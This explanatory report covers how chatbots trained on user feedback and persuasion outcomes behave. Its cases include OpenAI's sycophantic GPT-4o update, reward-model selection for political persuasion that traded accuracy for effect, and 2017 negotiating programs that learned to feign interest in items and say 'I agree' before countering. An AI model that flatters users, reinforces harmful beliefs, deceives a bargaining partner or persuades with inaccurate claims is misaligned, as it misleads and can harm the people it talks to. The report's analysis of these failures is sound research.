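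Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, a subtler change that matters more for emotional support. When a user said they were having a bad day, the baseline ended its reply by asking what was on their mind. The moderate version assured them that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources. That reply may be more likely to get a heart, but it gives the person less reason to explain what went wrong.

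Han and colleagues suggest counting the reward for hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. A farewell would then earn the reward when the user was leaving but not in the middle of a conversation. They hadn't yet tested this proposal. Their public test measured hearts, not whether people returned or felt better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious failure with the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

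OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

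An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.3 on predicted approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a tenth of the total weight, the honest reply scores higher, 0.93 to 0.63. If it has half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering reply moves ahead once approval passes 40% of the total, so a developer could raise its weight several times without changing which reply scores higher, then get a very different model from one more increase. OpenAI's accounts don't include the real weights.

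Before its release, the update did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. The company gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

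The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had shaped the model. If a model is trained to win approval, checking whether it wins approval can't reveal that approval was the wrong target. Meta could catch the failure of version 12 in its public test because the test measured how people used the characters, while the reward model had learned mainly from paid raters.

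By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, let users choose among several default personalities and have more people test models before release. After three more days of investigation, OpenAI made more specific commitments in its second account. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when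 trials with users looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to announce even subtle updates.

### What the later reporting added

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of a ChatGPT update, and a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety were tested with users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

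The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected more clearly than OpenAI's accounts suggest. A member of that team told the reporters that HH had felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem, unless the company was counting only formal reports.

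The employees' account also suggests that return visits are a less reliable safeguard than they seemed. OpenAI first responded to the failure by promising more attention to long-term satisfaction, but people were already returning to HH more often during the trial. Because return visits show only approval, measuring for longer would help only if it also covered what happened to the people who returned.

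Restoring the previous version, from March, didn't remove the sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the March version had made the model better at mathematics, science and coding.

The problem may have persisted after OpenAI removed the April update because users' approval had also shaped GPT-4o in other ways. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says that researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on the users' choices. People involved in the training credited the model with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

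### What OpenAI has done since

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Many users found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI quickly restored paying users' access to GPT-4o. When it later announced the model's retirement, it explained that some of these users had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and style and needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths*).

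OpenAI was still under commercial pressure. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also began to let customers choose personalities such as "candid" or "friendly".

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when about 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Mint reports that officials had said internally that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. One user said the model had talked him out of suicide, while lawsuits alleged that it had encouraged others to kill themselves. These are accounts of individual cases, so they can't show how often the model helped or harmed people.

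There is better evidence that newer models flatter people less. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Outside research supports the direction of the change. A study involving City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI also consulted mental-health professionals, first 170 and later more than 80, and used their advice to build a test of whether a model asks the right questions and recognises urgency. Expert judgement has thus taken over part of the role users' approval had in April 2025.

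TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* describes a further update, released by OpenAI in March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as cliffhangers that invite another message. The cause of this habit isn't known, though a model trained to prolong conversations might well learn it. On 29 October, OpenAI changed the model in the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT to make its answers shorter and less flattering, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. It did not change the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers. Also in October, the company published new rules for its models' behaviour, dropping most of the detailed guidance on style and telling the models to adapt their tone to each person.

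Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage trust and can reinforce dangerous beliefs (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*). No court has established these claims. OpenAI's own account of April 2025 describes a mistake in weighing feedback, not an attempt to make people dependent.

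### Learning from the next message

A developer can often learn what was wrong with a response from the user's next message, whereas a thumbs-down shows only that something was wrong. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her tell a friend that she can't come to his wedding, and it drafts a formal letter of regret. She replies, "Too stiff, I've known him since school." She has identified the fault and added a fact about the friendship that no outside rater could have known.

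In *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for such messages in existing conversations with chatbots. These included corrections, complaints without a correction, requests for clarification, thanks, and repeated or rephrased requests. The researchers read a sample by hand and found explicit feedback in as many as 30% of the conversations. People evidently comment on what a chatbot has written far more readily than they press a button, although this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.1% of Meta AI's replies that received hearts, because one is a share of conversations and the other a share of replies.

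The researchers then used a language model to search more than a million conversations and found hundreds of thousands of examples of feedback. Models trained on these examples performed significantly better than they had before the training. This kind of feedback was more common in recent conversations than in older ones, perhaps because people now talk to chatbots more like they talk to other people.

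*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using the content of the follow-up message. In the wedding example, a language model would rewrite the letter in light of the woman's complaint. The new version becomes the preferred reply and the original the rejected one, as when a trainer edits a poor reply. The chat model learns from the pair, so it might write a warmer letter on the first attempt next time.

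Jin and colleagues developed a second method for messages without a useful correction. It summarises a user's earlier conversations as a "persona", a description of that person's preferences, which a reward model uses when scoring candidate replies. The same condolence message could then score highly for someone who likes to talk about feelings and poorly for someone who wants a list of practical steps. This addresses a weakness of ordinary reward models, which average such differences into a single score.

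The researchers used both methods to train models on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The resulting models did better than strong comparison models at following instructions and at suiting their replies to the individual. Similar feedback also improved performance on reasoning tests. These results are encouraging for a chatbot as an assistant, but they don't measure whether anyone felt comforted, trusted the chatbot more or reached an agreement.

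Follow-up messages are a less reliable sign of how users feel than of whether a task was done well. A user who wants a shorter email will usually say so, but someone hurt by a clumsy reply may close the app, leaving no message to learn from. A polite person may write "thanks, that helps" after useless advice. A rephrased question can mean that the first answer missed the point, or that it gave the user a better idea of what to ask.

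Corrections can also be wrong. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he read his partner's diary, and it suggests he owes her an apology. He replies, "No, she was hiding things, so I had every right." If the developer treats his objection like the complaint about the stiff letter, the rewritten reply will take his side, and the chat model will learn to prefer it to the honest one.

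## How is persuasion learned from feedback?

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people what they believe before and after a conversation, then train a model on the difference. This feedback is more direct than a thumbs-up or a complaint, which shows what a user thought of a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method in their 2025 experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues, in areas such as healthcare, housing and immigration. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

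The first of the three experiments used models with no special training in persuasion. Those conversations, along with the change of opinion measured at the end of each, became the training data for the second experiment.

### Copying good conversations or choosing good replies

The researchers tried two ways of using these data. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained models to copy what the persuader wrote in about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

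The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o. Given a conversation up to some point, it predicted how far the participant's opinion would eventually move. During a new conversation, the chat model generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest prediction. Suppose a woman objects that a new railway would cost too much. One candidate reply cites the cost of road congestion, another is a question about which costs worry her, and ten more take other approaches. If the reward model predicts a final shift of 9 points after the first reply and at most 7 after any other, she sees the first.

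Credit assignment is difficult because the outcome is measured only at the end of the conversation. A model trained on thousands of complete conversations partly solves this problem by estimating the outcome partway through. A question that helps three turns later can therefore score well if similar questions helped in the training conversations.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested both methods on a small and a large version of the open model Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion weights. Each participant talked with a model that used neither method, one of them, or both. Copying the successful conversations added 0.26 percentage points to the persuasive effect, which is indistinguishable from zero. Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.32 points, a clear gain, and combining the methods had no detectable extra benefit.

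Both methods used feedback, since the researchers used measured opinion changes to decide which conversations to copy. But a large change can come from an easily persuaded participant as well as from a good argument. If the same argument moves one person by 20 points and another by nothing, only the first conversation gets into the collection of successes. A reward model trained on both can learn that the argument moves people by about 10 points on average. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately, and the methods differed in other ways. The reward model learned from six times as many conversations, and using it required the chat model to write 12 replies for every one that a participant read.

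This gain came from best-of-n sampling, so the feedback trained only the reward model and left the chat model's weights unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that feedback can train a reward model to identify persuasive replies well, but it doesn't test whether a chat model could be trained to write such replies itself. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) do train the model that does the persuading, though against simulated listeners.

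### How far selection moves a chat model

Best-of-n sampling changes what participants see by a limited amount, and it is possible to calculate the limit. Imagine ranking every reply the chat model might write from worst to best, and let u be a reply's position in that ranking, from 0 to 1. Without selection, replies fall evenly across the range. For the winner of 12 to fall at position u, one reply has to land there and the other 11 below it, so a reply at u becomes 12u^11 times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winning replies gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance that developers use as a penalty in RLHF:

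KL(best-of-n, original) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 12, the limit is 2.485 − 0.917, or about 1.57 nats, the unit for divergences calculated with natural logarithms. For comparison, a model that starts with five equally likely replies and ends up always giving the same one has diverged from its starting point by ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. Over a seven-turn conversation, the limits add up to about 11 nats.

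Selection from 12 candidates cannot make any reply more than 12 times as likely, because the ratio 12u^11 is never more than 12. A reply that the chat model would write once in 10,000 attempts will reach a participant at most 12 times in 10,000. Meta's version 12 failed after reinforcement learning pushed it towards replies that its reward model scored unreliably. Selection can still favour a badly scored reply, but it can't keep moving the chat model further towards such replies.

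The same limit makes the method depend on variety among the candidate replies. If their eventual effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. That is a large improvement if the candidates differ widely, but almost none if they are 12 versions of the same paragraph.

This may explain why commercial models gained much less. The reward model made no difference to them in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third, where it chose from 20 candidates, for a weighted average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developers' training makes these models' answers more consistent, so the reward model has less variety to choose from. The reward model also chose only among replies written under the same instructions. Letting it choose between, say, a story and a set of statistics might have produced a larger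 gain.

On the small Llama model, selection raised the persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, slightly above the 8.6 points for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers warn that people with limited computing power could use such methods to build highly persuasive systems. But their reward model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, so they used a much larger model to select the small model's responses.

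### Size and developers' training

Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains were small relative to the extra computing. Across all the models, ten times as much computing in pretraining was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion, so a hundredfold increase would add a little over 3 points. Among open models that the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way, the tenfold gain was 1.83 points. This comparison is fairer because only the underlying model varied. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, an earlier study of written messages, also concluded that the gains shrank as models grew.

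Among commercial models, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness. The table shows results from the 2025 experiments for four of them, with outside estimates of how much computing each required.

| Model | Estimated pretraining compute, compared with GPT-4o | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 points |
| GPT-4.5 | about 5.5 | 10.51 points |
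| Grok-3 | about 12 | 9.05 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o differ only in the training OpenAI gave them after pretraining. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive. If each tenfold increase in computing adds 1.59 points, a developer would need about 160 times as much computing to get the same improvement from a larger model.

OpenAI hasn't published what it changed between the two versions. The newer one dates from 27 March 2025, so it is probably the version OpenAI restored after withdrawing its sycophantic April update. Sam Altman described the restored version as too sycophantic as well. Training on users' approval may have made the newer version more persuasive as a side effect, but the experiment can't show this because OpenAI could have changed many other things at the same time.

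### Instructions and personal information

Instructions to the model mattered about as much as the reward model did. Hackenburg and colleagues compared seven strategies with a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. The next best instruction added 1.37 points. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views at length, are well regarded among campaigners but did worse than the plain request.

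*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two later experiments, with 19,145 people, that reused the instruction about facts word for word and got mixed results. In the first experiment, the instruction made no overall difference. It helped Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 slightly, but GPT-4.1 raised the share of people taking its side by 12.7 percentage points with the instruction, compared with 17.1 without it. A strategy that works for one model can evidently fail with another, so a developer would need to test each new model on people.

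Personal information about the participant had a small effect in the 2025 experiments, which compared AI systems with and without it. No method of using it added more than 1 point, even when the reward model was given the person's opinion, reasons, age, education, politics and trust in AI. Earlier work had suggested a much larger effect. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) cites *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* as reporting that GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. But that comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it doesn't show how much the information contributed.

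### Why more facts mean more errors

The successful methods all made the models state more facts. To measure this, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract every checkable claim from the conversations, 466,769 in all. Another version of GPT-4o then searched the web and scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

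The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Using the reward model also added about one claim per conversation on the open models. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all experimental conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

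These are associations, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or organise its case better. Still, the pattern held across instructions, reward models and differences between models, and it appeared again in the 2026 experiments.

Most of the claims were sound. The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose:

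| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Copying successful conversations (open models) | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Moving from the older to the newer GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The instruction to use facts similarly reduced accuracy. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, and GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

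Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that false claims are more persuasive, even though a speaker who makes them can invent whatever the argument needs. When they told the large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. Conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive either, once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors therefore look like a by-product of making many claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts on demand will use up the ones it knows well and continue with ones it doesn't.

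Training on belief change does nothing to discourage false claims. If a participant can't tell that a statistic is false, it raises the reward as much as a true one would. This isn't reward hacking, because the score still measures what the researchers intended, which was whether the person changed their mind. Accuracy wasn't part of the target. A developer could add a fact-checker's score to the reward, as OpenAI combines signals for correctness and approval, but the 2025 experiments didn't try it.

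To estimate the combined effect of the factors that increase persuasion, the researchers used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the AI model, its instructions and its training. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who had started out opposed, they moved opinions by 26.5 points. Each contained about 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

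The overall ranking of these methods stayed the same after peer review. In the version published in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that training after pretraining increased persuasiveness by up to 51% and instructions by up to 27%, while model size and personalisation had smaller effects.

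### Talking compared with reading

Two of the 2025 experiments included groups who read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model instead of talking with it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o (2.94 points) and 52% more for GPT-4.5 (3.60 points).

This difference comes from delivery rather than learning, since the same model, with the same weights, wrote the message and held the conversation. In conversation, a persuader can answer the objection a person actually has, and can also say much more. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues ran, the chatbots typically wrote 614 words, three times the length of the written message. If the number of facts matters as much as it appears to, some of conversation's advantage may come from its length.

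*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), an American study on controversial issues, found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their own experiments were much larger, so they could detect differences that a smaller study would miss.

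### AI systems against expert persuaders

In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with people who are good at persuasion. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The AI systems were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none used a reward model to choose its replies. For the political conversations, the researchers prepared the models only by giving them a few lines of text telling them to use facts, the strategy that feedback had shown to work best in 2025.

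The human persuaders had considerable help. To find talented members of the public, the researchers ran a four-round tournament of 1,154 people and invited about the top tenth. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten issues by vote. They had three weeks' notice, spent about eight hours on paid research and practised on real participants. Each could earn bonuses based on results, with a top prize of £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations.

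| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI systems' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The tournament selected for results, much as the reward model did in 2025. Its winners were 2.5 points more persuasive than random members of the public, though they also had more practice and better pay.

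Averages could hide a few unusually persuasive people, so the researchers estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The best, a debater who had received coaching, reached 9.9 points, below the AI systems' average of 13.9. The AI systems were also more persuasive on all ten issues. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

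The canvassers in the donation experiment had a familiar task, since their firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Claude increased donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did, a lead of 14.7 percentage points of the £1 bonus, with a margin of error of about 3.4 either way. Text chat may have handicapped people who normally work by voice and in person, and giving away part of a £1 windfall is a much smaller decision than setting up a monthly payment.

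### What coaching did for the debaters

Until this point the debaters had received no feedback on how persuasive they were. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could reread their old conversations, see how much each had shifted the other person's view, and practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in a past conversation. The tool combined feedback on results with examples to copy, which the 2025 researchers had given their models separately.

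After coaching, the debaters' style was closer to the AI's. Their messages were 19% longer, and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (margin of error −0.5 to +2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. Compared with the AI systems in the same experiment, they were 6.0 points less persuasive before coaching and 4.1 points less persuasive after.

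Eight hours is a short course, and the debaters already averaged nearly nine years of competitive experience, so this is weak evidence about how much people can learn from such feedback in general. Another part of the experiment suggests that speed held the debaters back. They took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers slowed some AI systems down to 92 seconds per reply and had them write about as briefly as the debaters, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7).

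Participants' ratings of the slower systems fell most for strength of argument and for how much participants had learned, by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by 6 to 7 points. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims predicted 75%.

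The constraint changed length, speed and factual content together, so we can't tell which was responsible. When held to a human pace, the AI systems argued about as well per reply as coached champions. At their own pace they could say much more, and people in a text chat don't have to listen in real time.

### A study in which copying helped

In October 2026, Dalmiere and colleagues reported almost the opposite of the 2025 result about training. They had 835 American adults read short texts on ten divisive issues, such as statehood for Washington DC and whether to keep the penny, and rate their agreement before and after each text. One group read neutral texts, one read texts by GPT-4, and three read texts by successive versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. All the models tailored their texts to the reader's profile.

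The researchers trained the first version on conspiracy websites because the original model kept refusing to write persuasively. They then fine-tuned it on arguments from a persuasion dataset published by Anthropic. Only the last stage used information about which arguments had worked. In that stage, they applied a variant of direct preference optimisation to pairs of arguments for the same claim, where one had moved its readers more than the other.

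| Text | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy training only | 0.103 |
| With persuasive arguments added | 0.178 |
| With preference optimisation added | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Copying persuasive arguments increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest but statistically clear effect. Training on data on which arguments had worked better added only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

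The two studies differed in their starting models and their feedback. Dalmiere and colleagues began with a model trained on conspiracy websites, which could improve a lot from training on competent arguments, whereas the Llama models in the 2025 experiments had already learned to converse from 100,000 general dialogues. Dalmiere and colleagues also took their preference pairs from the dataset they had just used for fine-tuning, so the last stage added little new information. The 2025 reward model learned from tens of thousands of new conversations and continued to choose replies during live conversations.

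The later study should be treated cautiously, partly because its researchers didn't register their plans in advance. They also acknowledge that failing to find a difference doesn't prove that preference optimisation is useless. The effects varied with people's initial opinions, and a supplementary analysis that accounts for this puts preference optimisation below fine-tuning, and GPT-4 above neutral text, at every level of initial opinion tested. Those results are hard to reconcile with the averages in the table. The study provides some evidence that copying can teach a weak model to persuade, but little evidence about feedback from live conversations.

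### Persuasion outside a paid study

All the participants in these experiments had agreed to take part for money. Many stayed longer than they had to, which suggests they found the conversations interesting, but the samples did not include people who ignore political messages altogether. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the effects measured in studies have not carried over to the real world, because AI systems "can't make you listen".

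The comparison with advertising has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues found that talking with a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for watching a campaign video. The video lasted at most a minute, while the chat typically lasted seven turns. A campaign can show a one-minute advert to millions of people who didn't ask for it, but would have to persuade each of them to start a chat.

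Political opponents can also attack the chatbot's credibility. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. This was one warning in one session, and a real campaign could repeat it for months.

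Most of the evidence comes from typed conversation between strangers. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that language models can also persuade people in audio. But speech would remove much of the models' speed advantage, since a listener can't skim. The expert persuaders might also do better in person or with people who already know and trust them, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested neither.

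How long the effects last matters particularly for learning from feedback. As reported earlier, most of the AI systems' effect on political opinions had faded after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation study, neither the AI system nor the canvassers detectably affected a new decision about giving about four and a half months later.

Neither these follow-ups nor the one-month follow-up from 2025 tested a system that used a reward model to choose its replies. Nobody has measured whether the extra 2.32 points lasted even a week. The reward model had learned from opinions that people gave minutes after talking, so a reply that won brief agreement counted as much as one that changed someone's mind for good. Training it on opinions collected a month later would correct this, but the researchers would have to wait a month for each batch of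 feedback, and many participants would not come back.

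## Can simulated partners and AI judges replace human feedback?

Feedback from whole conversations takes people a lot of time. Participants spent more than 8,000 hours on the conversations used to train Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model. Reinforcement learning is even more demanding because it needs new conversations after every change to the model. Liu and colleagues, who trained a persuasive model this way in 2026, generated 64 conversations for each update, and few developers could recruit that many people each time.

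Raters are cheaper, but most judge one reply at a time and can't tell which reply would have led to a deal several turns later. Developers have therefore tried using one language model to play the other person and another to judge the result.

### Which turn earned the agreement?

Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot is writing to a customer whose table has arrived cracked for the second time. The shop wants her to accept a repair instead of a refund. She agrees after the chatbot's sixth reply, and a judge scores the result 0.9 out of 1. The table below uses invented numbers to show three ways to reward the replies.

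| Chatbot's reply | Final score for every reply | Final score × judged contribution | Change in her willingness to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Apologises for sending a second damaged table | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 | +0.15 |
| 2. Asks when she needs it | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | +0.10 |
| 3. Quotes the refund policy | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | −0.15 |
| 4. Offers a repair at her home on Friday | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | +0.35 |
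| 5. Adds £40 off | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | +0.15 |
| 6. Confirms the time | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | +0.10 |

When the only reward comes at the end of a conversation, quoting the refund policy gets the same reward as the apology. The method can still work, because over thousands of conversations apologies will appear more often in the successful ones. But the pattern emerges slowly, since every successful conversation also contains replies that did nothing or made things worse.

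A judge who reads the finished conversation can tell which replies were useful. Measuring the customer's willingness after every reply also catches the mistake in the third reply as it happens. However, the apology scores only 0.15 by this measure, even if the customer would have refused the repair without it.

A learning algorithm can correct for this with a value network, a second model that predicts how much reward is still to come from any point in a conversation. The algorithm then calculates:

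credit = reward for this reply + expected later reward after it − expected reward before it

Suppose conversations that start this badly usually gain 0.40, and those with a good apology usually gain 0.50 after the apology. The apology's credit is 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.25, which is more than its immediate effect of 0.15. If the value network predicts a further gain of 0.45 before the third reply, which quotes the policy, and 0.40 after it, that reply's credit is −0.15 + 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.20.

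This requires knowing how willing the customer was after each reply. Asking a real customer six times would spoil the conversation, but a researcher can question a simulated one as often as necessary and delete the answers.

### A negotiator that practised on a program

The idea is older than today's chatbots. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations in which pairs of online workers divided a few books, hats and balls. Each worker had a private value for every item, with all the items together worth 10 points. If the pair failed to agree, both got nothing. A small neural network trained to imitate these conversations wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily.

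The researchers tried two improvements. In the first, the network negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitation model, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to use words that had led to high scores. A word's credit fell by 5% for every word that came after it. In a typical negotiation of about 50 words, the first word therefore got about 8% as much credit as the last, so an early apology would have received little credit for a good result.

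In the second improvement, called rollouts, the program wrote 10 candidates for each message, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each candidate, and sent the one with the highest average score. This left the model's weights unchanged.

Lewis and colleagues kept the practice partner fixed because, when both programs learned at once, their language drifted away from human English. Two programs can communicate with each other without writing as people do. The researchers also had the learning program go back to imitating the human conversations after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. Its language still drifted somewhat, and it became slightly worse at predicting human messages (its perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.86).

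Each version then negotiated with the imitation model and with online workers, who believed their partner was human. Failed negotiations scored zero.

| Version | Score against the imitation model | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
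| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 1.7 points against the simulated partner but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The version with both improvements averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal with a person, but 43% of its negotiations with people failed. Lewis and colleagues state that reinforcement learning outperformed imitation with humans, but this is true only of the negotiations that ended in a deal (6.4 points versus 6.2).

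The trained programs tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked on the imitation model, which had learned to compromise from human conversations, but many real people preferred getting nothing to giving in. The programs also often wrote "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed people. In the human conversations, messages that began that way usually came just before a deal, so the programs had apparently learned to use the phrase to get offers accepted.

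The programs also learned to feign interest in items they didn't value. In one negotiation, each hat was worth 5 points to the program, while the books and the ball were worth nothing. It asked for everything except the ball. When the other person refused, it gave up the books and kept both hats, scoring 10 points to the person's 6. Nobody had programmed this tactic, which is a bargaining skill of a sort, although it depends on deceiving the other side.

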